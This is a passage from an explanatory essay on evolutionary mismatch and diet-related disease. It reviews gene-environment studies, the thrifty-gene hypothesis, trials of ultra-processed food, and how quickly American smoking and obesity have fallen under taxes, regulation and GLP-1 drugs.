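G is 1 for people who carry the variant and 0 for others, and E is 1 in town and 0 in a herding camp. The variant changes risk by b in the camp and by b + d in town. Mismatch of this kind predicts that b is negative and b + d is positive, meaning that the variant protects people in the camp but raises their risk in town. If b is also positive, the variant was already harmful in the camp, and town life only changed the size of the harm.

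Biobanks in rich countries are poorly suited to this test because nearly everyone in them eats processed food. Diets vary much more among the Turkana and Orang Asli, but researchers can recruit only thousands of them, and most genetic variants have tiny effects. Lea and colleagues therefore suggest starting with variants that already show signs of selection, combining many variants into one score, or measuring gene activity.

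Variants of the gene *APOL1* are among the few clear cases so far. They protect people in Africa against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, but raise the risk of kidney disease among African Americans. The results for food are less clear. In *Divergent biological consequences of APOE isoforms across industrialized and non-industrial environments*, Watowich, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested a variant called *APOE* ε4 in 1,966 Turkana and Orang Asli. In industrial countries, this variant raises the risk of heart disease and greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's. In both of the populations they tested, it raised cholesterol whether people lived traditionally or in towns. Its effect on the immune system depended on lifestyle among the Orang Asli but not among the Turkana, and women who carried it did not have more children.

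The method also cannot detect a mismatch caused by a gene variant that everyone carries, because it relies on comparing carriers with non-carriers. An appetite for sugar that all humans share could be a clear case of mismatch, and this test would miss it.

### The thrifty-gene hypothesis

In 1962, the American geneticist James Neel proposed that selection had favoured a "thrifty" genotype that helped people survive famine by storing fat efficiently in good times, but that now causes diabetes. Researchers later used this hypothesis to explain high rates of diabetes among the Pima and Pacific islanders. Brassington, Arner and colleagues (2024) assess the predictions of the hypothesis and its later versions in *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses*.

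The mismatch hypothesis correctly predicts that genes affect who gets diabetes and that the disease is rare among people who live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming, but many other hypotheses predict the same. The evidence is mixed on whether past selection favoured the variants that now cause disease. One study found that selection had acted on variants linked to coronary disease more often than expected by chance, while another found no such pattern among 30 sites in the genome linked to diabetes and obesity. The most important prediction, that these variants help people who live traditionally, has hardly been properly tested.

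The best candidate for a thrifty gene is a variant of *CREBRF* that is common in Samoa. It shows signs of past selection, and in laboratory cells it reduces energy use and increases fat storage. People who carry it are about 1.3 times as likely to be obese but less likely to have diabetes, the disease Neel proposed thrifty genes to explain.

Neel's account of famine has held up less well. Records do not show that hunter-gatherers starved especially often, and hunter-gatherers usually share food, which evens out who survives a shortage. Early farmers were often hungrier, and *Rewriting Human History and Empowering Indigenous Communities with Genome Editing Tools* points out that food shortages threatened everyone's ancestors. Thrifty genes should then be common everywhere, and cannot explain why one people has more diabetes than another. Akbari and colleagues also found that genetic scores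 for body fat fell in West Eurasia over the past 10,000 years, the opposite of what one would expect there under the hypothesis.

The Orang Asli show how much diet and body fat can change without new genes. Brassington and colleagues report early data from more than 600 people in ten villages. Across the villages, the share of people who had recently eaten wild meat ranged from 3 to 94 per cent, and average body fat ranged from 18 to 34 per cent in women and from 10 to 19 per cent in men. Waists were larger nearer the capital, Kuala Lumpur. Most of this change took place within one or two generations. The villages belong to several ethnic groups, so ancestry may account for some of the differences. The team is now sequencing genomes to test whether variants that were favoured by past selection and help people who live traditionally also raise the risk of heart disease and diabetes in people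 who depend more on the market.

A more modest version of Neel's idea remains plausible. Humans carry more fat than other primates, perhaps because a large brain needs a reserve of energy. If all humans share this tendency to store fat, almost anyone will gain weight when food is rich and cheap.

### Trials of ultra-processed food

Unlike comparisons between villages and towns, experiments can isolate the effect of food. Most of the recent ones concern *ultra-processed* food, a category the Brazilian epidemiologist Carlos Monteiro devised for factory products made largely from refined ingredients and additives that home cooks rarely use.

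In a trial published in 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health kept 20 adults on a hospital ward for four weeks. Each spent two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on minimally processed food. The meals on offer contained equal amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people ate as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, but lost 0.9 kg on the other diet. A kilogram of body fat stores about 7,700 calories, so the extra 7,000 calories over two weeks explain about half of the 1.8 kg difference. Much of the rest was probably water.

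In a smaller Japanese trial in 2024, nine overweight men ate about 800 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet. The effect was weaker in a longer British trial, which Samuel Dicken and colleagues published in 2025. They delivered food to the homes of 55 adults, who spent eight weeks on each diet. Both diets followed official advice on healthy eating, and people lost weight on both, about 2 per cent on minimally processed food and 1 per cent on ultra-processed food.

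People tend to eat more on an ultra-processed diet partly because the food is often soft and packs many calories into each mouthful. Hall's volunteers ate it faster than minimally processed food. The researchers matched the two diets for fibre by dissolving supplements in drinks, so the solid food in the ultra-processed diet was still denser in calories. In interim results that Hall released in 2024 from a second trial, people ate roughly 1,000 calories a day more on a dense, highly palatable ultra-processed diet than on a minimally processed one. Most of that excess disappeared when the ultra-processed diet was less dense and less palatable.

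In a 2025 trial led from Copenhagen, 43 young men gained about a kilogram more fat during three weeks of ultra-processed food than during three weeks of unprocessed food, even though the researchers had set the same number of calories for both diets. This suggests that something besides calories may affect how much fat people gain. However, the men lived at home, so the researchers could not be sure that they ate exactly what they were given.

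These trials give good evidence that industrial food can make people eat more than they need, at least for a few weeks. They cannot show how much weight people would gain over years, because weight gain slows as a heavier body uses more energy.

### Eating more or moving less

Machines and desk jobs explain only a small part of the weight gain in industrial societies. In 2025 Amanda McGrosky and colleagues compared the energy use of 4,213 adults in 34 populations, including foragers, farmers and people in industrial societies. The measurements came from doubly labelled water, which contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen that leave the body at a speed that depends on how much energy a person uses. After adjusting for body size, they found that people in richer societies used only slightly less energy, and that this difference accounted for about a tenth of the rise in obesity that comes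 with economic development. By elimination, most of the rest comes from eating more.

Kraft, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *Physical activity and cardiometabolic health across an extreme lifestyle gradient*, fitted 1,075 Orang Asli adults with motion sensors. People in the most active villages took about 15,000 steps a day and those in the least active about 5,000. More active people were healthier, but differences in activity typically explained only about 4 per cent of the link between urban life and poor health, and never more than 22 per cent. These estimates may be too low because a week of sensor data is an imperfect measure of years of activity, or too high because illness can make people less active.

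There is some contrary evidence. John Speakman and colleagues reported in 2023 that energy use in the United States and Europe, adjusted for body size, had fallen by about 6 to 8 per cent since the late 1980s. But they traced the fall to the energy people use at rest, and found that the energy used in activity had, if anything, increased.

Higher intake is therefore the better-supported explanation of weight gain. Exercise matters more for other aspects of health. Lea and colleagues note that people in industrial countries who are as active as foragers have similarly low rates of heart disease. Town life also reduces activity most in old age. Kraft and colleagues estimate that a 75-year-old takes about 3,600 steps a day in the most urban places and 11,500 in the least urban.

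### What people lost and what they gained

Much of what kept traditional populations lean was scarcity and hard work rather than know-how. Turkana herders rarely ate sugar because they could rarely get it, and they had no customs for resisting it because they had never needed any. They ate once a day and walked long distances to find pasture out of necessity. Herders who move to town leave these conditions behind, but they have not forgotten any customs that would keep them lean there.

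Other practices did protect people, but usually against a particular danger. Treating maize with lime prevented a vitamin deficiency, and soaking cassava removed a poison. Neither protects against the harms of soft drinks, and a town dweller who eats enriched bread can do without both. The loss of cooking from basic ingredients probably matters more, since Hall's volunteers ate less when their meals were made that way. But those meals cost more and took more work to prepare, and women have usually done that work. A Tukanoan woman who no longer spends a quarter of her day on cassava has more time for other things.

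The greatest gain is that far fewer people starve. Alex de Waal, who studies famine, estimates that famines killed nearly a million people a year on average between 1870 and 1980, and fewer than a tenth as many a year in the decades that followed. Peace, railways and relief agencies account for much of the decline, along with cheap grain and food that keeps. Watowich and colleagues add that town life often brings better healthcare and less infectious disease. Part of the rise in heart disease and diabetes comes from people living long enough to reach the ages at which these diseases are common. The gains have not reached everyone. Kraft and colleagues found that many Orang Asli still went short of food even as packaged snacks and sweetened tea replaced what they used to eat.

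### Who made the new surroundings

This evidence supports the mismatch account of industrial food fairly well. Close relatives become ill at very different rates in different surroundings, and the trials identify food as one cause. The evolutionary history of the particular genes involved remains unproven. A niche construction theorist can fairly reply that people built these surroundings, but the people living in them had very different degrees of choice. Many Turkana moved to town for work, and many Tokelauans chose to emigrate. Settlers took the Pima's water, and the government then decided what went into the Pima's rations. Logging, oil palm plantations and resettlement schemes changed the forests of the Orang Asli, often without their consent.

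Watowich and colleagues found similar links between urban life and health among the Turkana and the Orang Asli, despite their different histories. Sugar affects the body the same way whether or not people chose the new diet. Control matters more when people try to repair the damage. Laland and Brown assume that people harmed by a change can build something better, but the Pima, who knew how to farm the desert, could not do it without their river. Congress settled their claim to a share of the water in 2004, more than a century after settlers diverted it.

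## Smoking and obesity as tests of quick cultural correction

Laland and Brown expect most repairs to come sooner than the Pima's water settlement did, but they do not say how soon. Smoking and obesity can be used to quantify the claim. People created both problems, both cause a great deal of illness, and American government surveys have tracked them since the 1960s.

### How long Americans took to halve smoking

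Correction time is how long a population takes to halve a harm it brought on itself, measured here from the harm's peak or from the first reliable figure near it. Halving is an arbitrary target, but it allows comparisons between harms of different sizes.

In 1965, 42.4 per cent of American adults smoked cigarettes, according to CDC's *Percentage of adults who were current, former, or never smokers*, a table from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Half of that is 21.2 per cent. The figure was 21.6 per cent in 2003 and 20.9 per cent in 2004. If it fell evenly between those surveys, it crossed the halfway mark after

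(21.6 − 21.2) ÷ (21.6 − 20.9) = 0.57

of a year. The correction time is therefore 2003.6 − 1965 = 38.6 years. Each survey has a margin of error of up to 1.2 points, so the true time could be a few years shorter or longer.

The second halving of the smoking rate took about half as long as the first. *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026) gives rates of 10.8 per cent for 2023 and 9.9 per cent for 2024, so smoking fell to a quarter of its 1965 level in about 2023. *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) puts the rate at 9.1 per cent in 2025.

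The same calculation for people with different amounts of schooling gives very different results:

| American adults | Share who smoked at the start | Reached half | Correction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, first halving | 42.4% (1965) | 2003–04 | 39 years |
| All, second halving | 21.2% (2003–04) | 2023 | 20 years |
| 16 or more years of education | 28.8% (1970) | 1989 | 19 years |
| 12 years of education | 39.3% (1970) | Not by 2006 (26.0%) | Over 36 years |

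Thirty-nine years is short compared with the time a gene takes to spread, but it was a long time for people who smoked. The US Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans prematurely since 1964. Disease also lags behind smoking, so the lung cancer death rate among American men peaked around 1990 and did not halve until about 2017.

According to the CDC table, the share of adults who smoked fell by 12.3 points between 1965 and 1985, while the share of former smokers rose by 10.6 and the share who had never smoked rose by only 1.8. Over the next two decades, smoking fell by another 9.3 points, but the share of former smokers fell too, and the share who had never smoked rose by 12.4. The decline came mostly from smokers quitting at first, and later mostly from older smokers dying and young people not starting, which is bound to take decades.

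### What brought smoking down

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients in London hospitals with other patients. Only 0.3 per cent of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 4.2 per cent of the other men. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar results in the United States the same year. Critics objected that sick people might misremember how much they had smoked, so in 1951 Doll and Hill asked about 40,000 British doctors about their habits and then recorded their deaths. The heavier smokers died of lung cancer far more often. In 1964 the Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and from 1966 American cigarette packs carried a mild warning.

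From 1967, American broadcasters that ran cigarette advertisements also had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. Smoking fell by five percentage points between 1965 and 1970. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971, which also ended the broadcasters' obligation to carry anti-smoking messages. Smoking fell by only 0.3 points between 1970 and 1974. Two surveys are weak evidence, but the sequence suggests that the messages did more to reduce smoking than the advertisements did to sustain it.

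Simulation models can estimate how much each measure contributed. *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model* describes a recent version of the best known. It assumes that a 10 per cent rise in price cuts smoking by 6 per cent at ages 14 to 17 but by only 1 per cent at ages 35 to 64. The average price of a pack, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.75 in 1993 to $6.60 in 2019. An earlier version of SimSmoke covered the half-century from 1965 and attributed these reductions in smoking to each measure by 2014:

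- the broadcast messages of 1967 to 1970: about 24 per cent
- higher prices: 24 per cent
- smoke-free laws, help with quitting and spending on tobacco control: 3 to 5.5 per cent each.

Together, the policies in the model cut smoking by slightly more than half. The large figure for a broadcasting rule that lasted less than four years depends on the assumption that people the messages kept from smoking never smoked later. The figure probably also includes some of the effect of the 1964 report, which came out shortly before the rule.

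Comparisons between countries give an independent check. *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* (Flor, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) related policies in 175 countries to changes in smoking between 2009 and 2017. A rise of ten percentage points in the cost of half a pack a day, as a share of average income per head, was associated with about 7 per cent less smoking. Each step up a five-point scale of strictness was associated with 2.1 per cent less smoking for health warnings, 1.8 for advertising bans and 1.0 for smoking bans.

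Flor and colleagues then estimated how stronger policies would have affected smoking in 155 countries with 924 million smokers. If all of them had raised prices to about $7.73 a pack in 2009, adjusted for local purchasing power, there would have been 53 million fewer smokers by 2017. The strictest warnings and bans would have meant 49 million fewer. Even all these known remedies together would have reduced the number of smokers by only about 100 million, or 11 per cent, in eight years. The true effect could be smaller still, since countries often pass strict laws when people there have already begun to disapprove of smoking.

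Fortune (2026) lists the falling acceptability of smoking in public among the usual explanations for the American decline in smoking, alongside taxes and bans. Nobody has managed to measure the effect of changing norms separately. Laws changed norms by moving smokers outdoors, and voters who disliked smoke supported the laws.

### The industry's response

In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York to discuss the new research. A few weeks later they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, disputing the evidence and promising to fund further study. They paid for research and publicity that kept the question looking open long after most experts considered it settled. Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, summarized the strategy as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

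The companies also sold filtered and "light" cigarettes to smokers worried about their health. Machines measured less tar in the smoke of light cigarettes, but people drew on them harder or smoked more of them, and got little or no benefit. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

Slow harm is hard for people to notice without help, and the tobacco companies spent heavily to keep it hard to notice. We can't know how many years this added to the correction, because no comparable country had cigarettes without a tobacco industry. Efforts to reduce smoking still face resistance. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026) reports that the industry spends $8 billion a year on marketing cigarettes in the United States. It also says that the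 US government has eliminated the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, along with an advertising campaign that had helped more than a million people quit.

### Who still smokes

Smoking is now concentrated among poorer and less educated Americans. Agaku found that 2.9 per cent of people with a graduate education smoked in 2024, compared with 28.7 per cent of those whose highest qualification was the GED, a test that replaces a high-school diploma. The rate was 5.6 per cent in high-income households and 15.8 per cent in low-income ones. Some groups were decades behind others, a difference that a single national correction time leaves out.

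Worldwide, the share of people aged 15 and over who use tobacco fell from 33.1 per cent in 2000 to 19.5 per cent in 2024, according to the World Health Organization's report on tobacco trends (WHO 2025). These figures include chewing tobacco as well as smoking. On current projections, the rate will reach half its 2000 level in the early 2030s. Among women, it had already halved by about 2018, from 16.5 to 8.25 per cent. Among men, it has fallen only from 49.8 to 32.5 per cent and may not halve until the late 2030s.

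Tobacco use in the WHO region of South-East Asia, which includes India, fell from 54.1 to 23.4 per cent. In the Western Pacific, which includes China, it fell only from 28.7 to 22.9 per cent, and 43 per cent of men there still use tobacco. Because the world's population has grown, the number of users worldwide has fallen much less than the percentage, from 1.38 billion to 1.2 billion, according to EMPHNET's *WHO tobacco trends report*. Tobacco use is rising in 12 countries.

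Governments could make much more use of tobacco taxes, the most effective measure against smoking. *Tobacco control policy and regulation from diverse perspectives and contexts* (Hefler, 2024) summarises work by Ngo and colleagues, who calculated that changes in tobacco taxes between 2014 and 2020 cut the world's cigarette consumption by about 3 per cent, and that the best available tax policies could have cut it by 21 per cent.

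### Vaping as a partial correction

Some of the recent decline in American smoking is a switch to another source of nicotine. *Tobacco Product Use Among Adults*, by Arrazola, Husten and colleagues, reports that between 2017 and 2023 the number of adults who only smoked cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million, while the number who only vaped rose by about 7.2 million. Agaku found that 3.4 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 24 smoked in 2024 and 14.8 per cent vaped.

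Whether this counts as correction depends on which harm one measures. E-cigarettes burn no tobacco and expose users to far fewer cancer-causing chemicals. Trials show that they help more smokers quit than nicotine patches or gum do. If the harm is lung disease and cancer, a smoker who switches completely is better off, although the effects of vaping for forty years are unknown. If the harm is addiction, the young adults of 2024 look much less like a success. Children aged 13 to 15 are on average nine times as likely as adults to vape, according to health-inequalities.eu's *Global trends in tobacco use and youth vaping* (2025). In UN News (2025), Etienne Krug of the World Health Organization said that e-cigarettes risk undoing decades of progress.

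### Obesity over the same period

Obesity rose for most of the time that smoking was falling. Fryar, Afful and Saif (2026), in *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults*, report figures from surveys in which technicians measured people's height and weight:

| Years | Obesity, ages 20–74 | Severe obesity, ages 20–74 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 13.4% | 0.9% |
| 1976–80 | 15.0% | 1.4% |
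| 1988–94 | 23.2% | 3.0% |
| 1999–2000 | 30.9% | 5.0% |
| 2009–10 | 36.1% | 6.6% |
| 2017–18 | 42.8% | 9.6% |
| 2021–23 | 40.8% | 10.2% |

Halving the 2017–18 peak would bring the rate down to 21.4 per cent, a level the country passed in the 1980s or early 1990s. The latest fall of two points may not be real, because it is smaller than its standard error. The two estimates have standard errors of 1.9 and 2.0 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(1.9² + 2.0²) = 2.8 points.

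More recent figures come from Gallup polls that ask people their height and weight. Gallup's estimate of adult obesity fell from 39.9 per cent in 2022 to 36.4 per cent in 2026, according to The News International's *GLP-1 drugs cut US obesity from 39.9% to 36.4%* (2026). People tend to understate their weight, but a steady bias would not produce a decline.

On Gallup's figures, the obesity rate has therefore fallen by about 2.3 per cent of its level each year, close to the 2.5 per cent a year by which smoking fell between 1965 and 1970. At that pace, obesity would halve in about 30 years, in the early 2050s. After 1970, however, smoking almost stopped falling for four years, so an early decline is a poor guide to the next decade. But among Americans aged 2 to 19, obesity rose from 19.3 per cent in 2017–18 to 21.1 per cent in the 2021–23 survey, according to eMarketer's *US adult obesity rates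 are finally declining in US*.

The NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, a global network of health scientists, estimated that more than a billion people had obesity in 2022, including 159 million children and teenagers. Between 1990 and 2022, the obesity rate rose from 8.8 to 18.5 per cent among women and from 4.8 to 14.0 per cent among men. UNICEF reported in 2025 that obesity had overtaken underweight among people aged 5 to 19 worldwide, at 9.4 per cent compared with 9.2 per cent.

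### Taxes, labels and school programmes

Governments have tried to repeat the success of tobacco taxes by taxing sugary drinks. Mexico introduced a tax of one peso a litre in 2014, about 10 per cent of the price. Arantxa Colchero and colleagues found that purchases of taxed drinks were 5.5 per cent below the expected level in the first year and 9.7 per cent below it in the second. Philadelphia's much higher tax cut sales in the city's large shops by 51 per cent, but about a quarter of that fall was offset by higher sales in neighbouring towns.

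Britain designed its 2018 levy on sugary drinks to get manufacturers to reduce the sugar in them. Manufacturers pay nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and most changed their recipes before the levy began. Nina Rogers and colleagues later estimated that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 1.6 percentage points lower than earlier trends predicted. They found no such difference among boys of that age or among younger children. It is hard to see why reducing sugar would help only older girls, so the result needs confirmation.

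In 2016 Chile required black octagonal labels on packaged food high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories, stopped companies from marketing these products to children and banned their sale in schools. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues found that the sugar in households' purchases fell by about 10 per cent relative to the expected trend and calories by 3.5 per cent, or 16 calories per person per day. By a common rule of thumb, an adult who permanently eats 24 fewer calories a day ends up about one kilogram lighter after several years. The Chilean reduction would then make an adult about 0.7 kg lighter, if people did not make up the calories elsewhere.

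School programmes have had less effect. In a British trial called WAVES, schools gave children aged six and seven an extra half-hour of activity a day and ran cooking workshops with their parents for a year. The shops and kitchens the children returned to after school stayed the same. Peymané Adab and colleagues followed about 1,400 children in 54 schools and found no significant effect on weight.

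All these measures have clearer effects on purchases or recipes than on weight. A tax that costs little to run can still be worthwhile even if it prevents only a small share of obesity. But on present evidence, no combination of these measures would halve obesity within a few decades.

### The drugs that Laland and Brown imagined

In 2006, Laland and Brown suggested that "diet pills, medication, genetic engineering" or some similar technology might eventually fix the problem of salt, fat and sugar. GLP-1 drugs now look like the closest thing to such a fix. They imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, slowing the emptying of the stomach and acting on the brain to reduce hunger. The first of them reached the market in 2005 as a treatment for diabetes. American regulators approved a strong version, semaglutide, for weight loss in 2021 under the name Wegovy.

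In a trial of 1,961 adults without diabetes, people who injected semaglutide weekly lost an average of 14.9 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 per cent on a placebo. People on the highest dose of tirzepatide, which imitates two gut hormones, lost an average of about 21 per cent in 72 weeks. Semaglutide also lowered cardiovascular risk in a trial of 17,604 people with heart disease who were overweight but did not have diabetes. Over about three years, 6.5 per cent of those on the drug had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 8.0 per cent on a placebo. Common side effects of these drugs include nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea.

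People regain most of the lost weight when they stop taking the drugs. Researchers followed 327 people from the semaglutide trial for a year after treatment ended. Those who had taken the drug had lost 17.3 per cent of their weight during treatment, and they regained two-thirds of that loss. The drugs suppress appetite but don't change the food supply, so people whose appetite returns are surrounded by the same food as before. In this respect the drugs resemble glasses, but glasses are cheap and last for years, whereas Wegovy had a list price of about $1,350 a month when it went on sale in the United States.

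Manufacturers have since cut prices, and patents on semaglutide began to expire in 2026 in countries such as India and China. Even so, the World Health Organization projected in December 2025 that fewer than a tenth of the people who could benefit would have access to GLP-1 drugs by 2030.

Scott (2026), in *GLP-1 Drug Use Triples In Two Years As American Obesity Rate Falls*, reports that the share of US adults taking GLP-1 drugs for weight loss rose from 3 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025 and 11 per cent in 2026. Witters (2026), in *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High*, adds that 15 per cent have tried them.

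Weight-loss drugs are enough to account for Gallup's whole decline in adult obesity. Someone with a BMI of 35 who loses 15 per cent of their weight ends up just below 30, the threshold for obesity. If a third of the 11 per cent of adults now taking the drugs have crossed it, the national rate would fall by 3.7 points, slightly more than the 3.5 that Gallup recorded. Obesity has risen among children, few of whom take the drugs, which also suggests that better food did not cause the adult decline. In FactCheck.org's *Kennedy Distorts Stat in Celebrating Obesity Drop* (2026), experts said there was little evidence that changes in diet or lifestyle were responsible.

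Surveys that measured people's height and weight fit this explanation less well. In Fryar and colleagues' figures, obesity fell from 40.0 to 35.5 per cent among people aged 20 to 39 between 2017–18 and 2021–23, but rose from 44.8 to 46.4 per cent among those aged 40 to 59, who are more likely to take the drugs. These surveys are weak evidence about what has happened since, because they ended before most of the growth in use and neither change is statistically significant.

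*Is the US seeing a turning point in obesity rates?* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that Benjamin Rader, an epidemiologist at Boston Children's Hospital, was moderately confident the drugs were having an effect but said nobody had proved it. The article also cites a forecast that American obesity will rise from 42.5 per cent in 2022 to 46.9 per cent in 2035. The forecast relies largely on data from before the drugs became popular, but the forecasters reply that many patients stop taking the drugs within a year. A new round of surveys based on physical measurements would help resolve the question more than another forecast.

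Laland and Brown's prediction about technology has held up well. But they made it 15 years before an effective weight-loss drug went on sale, and American obesity rose by about eight percentage points in the meantime. The drugs therefore do not yet support the claim that such corrections are quick.

### Why smoking fell first

Several differences between cigarettes and fattening food could explain why the correction of smoking is far ahead of that of obesity. All of them would make smoking easier to correct, so comparing only these two cases cannot show which differences matter. Industrial trans fat is a useful third case because it shares some features with each. Manufacturers made it by hardening vegetable oil, and researchers showed in 1990 that it worsened cholesterol levels. Denmark limited it in 2003, and the United States required food labels to list it from 2006 and later banned its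 main source. Between 2000 and 2009, trans fat in the blood of white American adults fell by 58 per cent.

| | Cigarettes | Fattening food | Trans fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people give it up entirely? | Yes, though nicotine is addictive | No, everyone must eat | Yes, without noticing |
| How clear is the harm? | Very clear for one product | Clear for obesity, disputed for single foods | Clear for one ingredient |
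| Does it harm bystanders? | Yes, through smoke | Hardly | No |
| How many products are involved? | One main kind | Thousands | Many, with one ingredient in common |
| Could sellers replace it? | Not until vaping | Partly, as with diet drinks | Yes, with other fats |

Harm to bystanders explains less of the decline in smoking than one might expect. Trans fat harmed only the people who ate it, yet its use also declined quickly. Smoke-free laws also came late. According to *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*, restaurant bans covered less than 1 per cent of Americans before 2002, when smoking had already fallen nearly to half its 1965 level. The bans covered 77 per cent by 2014, so they may have contributed to the second halving of smoking, which was faster than the first. Non-smokers' complaints had also begun to change smokers' manners before the laws did.

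Clear evidence of harm was necessary for the decline in smoking, but it did not make the decline quick. College graduates halved their smoking in 19 years, while people with only a high-school education, who saw the same pack warnings, took far longer. Obesity rose even though most people know it is unhealthy.

The evidence better supports the number of products as an explanation. A cigarette tax raises the price of nearly all smoking. A soft drink tax does not change the price of other sources of calories, and the trials of ultra-processed food suggest that many kinds of soft, calorie-dense food lead people to overeat. Regulators could remove trans fat from thousands of products because it was a single ingredient, whereas the calories that cause obesity come from ingredients that people need. People therefore cannot respond to obesity by giving up food, while smokers have the clear goal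 of giving up cigarettes, even though addiction makes it hard to reach.

Corrections have come fastest where sellers could keep or increase their income by making them, which depends mainly on what else they can sell. Food companies could replace trans fat and keep their customers, and British drinks makers could do the same with much of their sugar. The makers of GLP-1 drugs earn more as obesity treatment spreads. Cigarette makers had nothing safer to offer that smokers wanted, so they fought the evidence for half a century. A population can still correct a harm against sellers' wishes, as happened with tobacco, but that took several decades. For most fattening food, companies would have to persuade people to eat less of what they sell, and so far none has found a way to profit from that.

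## How people's own changes create new mismatches

Laland and Brown expect few mismatches because people build their own surroundings. Defenders of the mismatch account can draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. People made nearly all the conditions that are new to city dwellers, including cigarettes, soft drinks and desk jobs, so most mismatches come from what people have built. If so, a species that builds more should have more mismatches, and humans build more than any other species.

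### Why technology rarely counts as a match

*Why Evolutionary Mismatches Are Ubiquitous While Evolutionary Matches Are Rare* (Yong and Kanazawa, 2025) defines an evolutionary match as a change, such as a new technology, that solves a problem of survival or reproduction that people could not otherwise solve, without creating a new problem. Supermarkets are not a match by this definition because they prevent hunger but also help people overeat.

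In their view, most technologies start as matches and later become mismatches. One cause is oversupply. A food supply designed to feed those least able to feed themselves provides too much for everyone else. Another is hyperstimulation, where a product triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in nature did. Cuckoos exploit such a response in other birds by laying eggs larger than the host's own. People also judge each experience against what they are used to, so a child who often eats very sweet food may find fruit dull. The opposite problem, hypostimulation, arises when technology does work that the body or mind used to do. Cars cause all three: towns spread out until people cannot manage without a car, drivers start to find walking slow, and they lose fitness because they walk less.

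People respond with gyms and standing desks, but Yong and Kanazawa expect the remedies to bring problems of their own in a "never-ending cycle".

Some proposed examples of mismatches created by people's own changes are weak. One is the suggestion that microwave ovens contribute to obesity because people no longer burn calories warming cold food inside the body. Food is mostly water, so warming half a kilogram from 5°C to 37°C takes about 0.5 × 32 = 16 calories, less than 1 per cent of what an adult uses in a day. People had also been eating hot food for hundreds of thousands of years before microwave ovens were invented.

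### Bias in the count

Yong and Kanazawa list the benefits and problems of a dozen technologies, including these:

| Technology | Initial benefit | Later problem |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | Safety from predators and weather | Too much time sitting indoors |
| Modern medicine | Less illness | Weaker immune systems, side effects |
| In vitro fertilisation (IVF) | A better chance of having a child later in life | More miscarriages and Down syndrome |
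| Social media | Communication | Anxiety about status |

A technology counts as a mismatch if it causes even one new problem, however large its benefits, which nearly guarantees that matches will be rare. Suppose a technology affects 20 aspects of life and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a new problem in each. If the chances are independent, it has only about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of causing no new problems. Most technologies would then be mismatches even if nearly all their effects were good.

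Yong and Kanazawa say that the size of the effect on fitness does not matter. They count medicine as a mismatch partly because it keeps alive people who would once have died, although survival is normally a benefit. Some of the problems also have other causes. The risk of Down syndrome, for instance, rises with the mother's age whether or not she uses IVF.

They also leave out simple tools such as nail clippers and mugs because they consider the problems these solve trivial. Excluding harmless objects, such as Laland and Brown's cup, raises the share of mismatches among the rest. They apply an easier test to their animal examples, offering beaver dams and termite mounds as matches while only speculating that these cause their builders no trouble. A spider's web, which exposes the spider to birds, would be a mismatch by their definition.

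Laland and Brown choose their examples just as selectively to support the opposite claim. To compare the two claims fairly, a researcher would have to pick technologies before looking at their effects, perhaps at random from a list of household goods, and estimate each one's net effect on fitness, health and satisfaction. Neither pair does this. The other pair's examples do show that useful inventions often cause harm, but not that they usually do more harm than good.

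### Building toward what sells

Proxy rewards give a better idea of which inventions will go wrong. Manufacturers improve whatever shoppers respond to, which for a soft drink is mainly taste and price. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes this kind of competition, in which competitors win by sending a signal that only stands in for what society wants from them.

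Suppose a company tries 100 recipes and sells the one that tastes best. If taste follows a bell curve, the winner will on average be 2.5 standard deviations tastier than a typical recipe. If taste and healthiness have a correlation of 0.5 among the recipes, the winner will be 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 standard deviations healthier. If the correlation is −0.3, it will be 0.75 standard deviations less healthy. Testing more recipes increases either difference in healthiness. With 10,000 recipes, the winner is about 3.9 standard deviations tastier and, if the correlation is −0.3, about 1.2 less healthy.

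Choosing food by taste therefore helped people when sweetness meant ripe fruit, but it harms them when the cheapest way to improve a recipe is to add sugar and fat. The correlations in this example are invented, but trials of ultra-processed food suggest that the real correlation between taste and health is unfavourable for many factory foods. For a cup or a warm coat, comfort and health mostly go together, so competition to make these goods more comfortable benefits people. The argument predicts trouble only from technologies that separate pleasure from lasting benefit.

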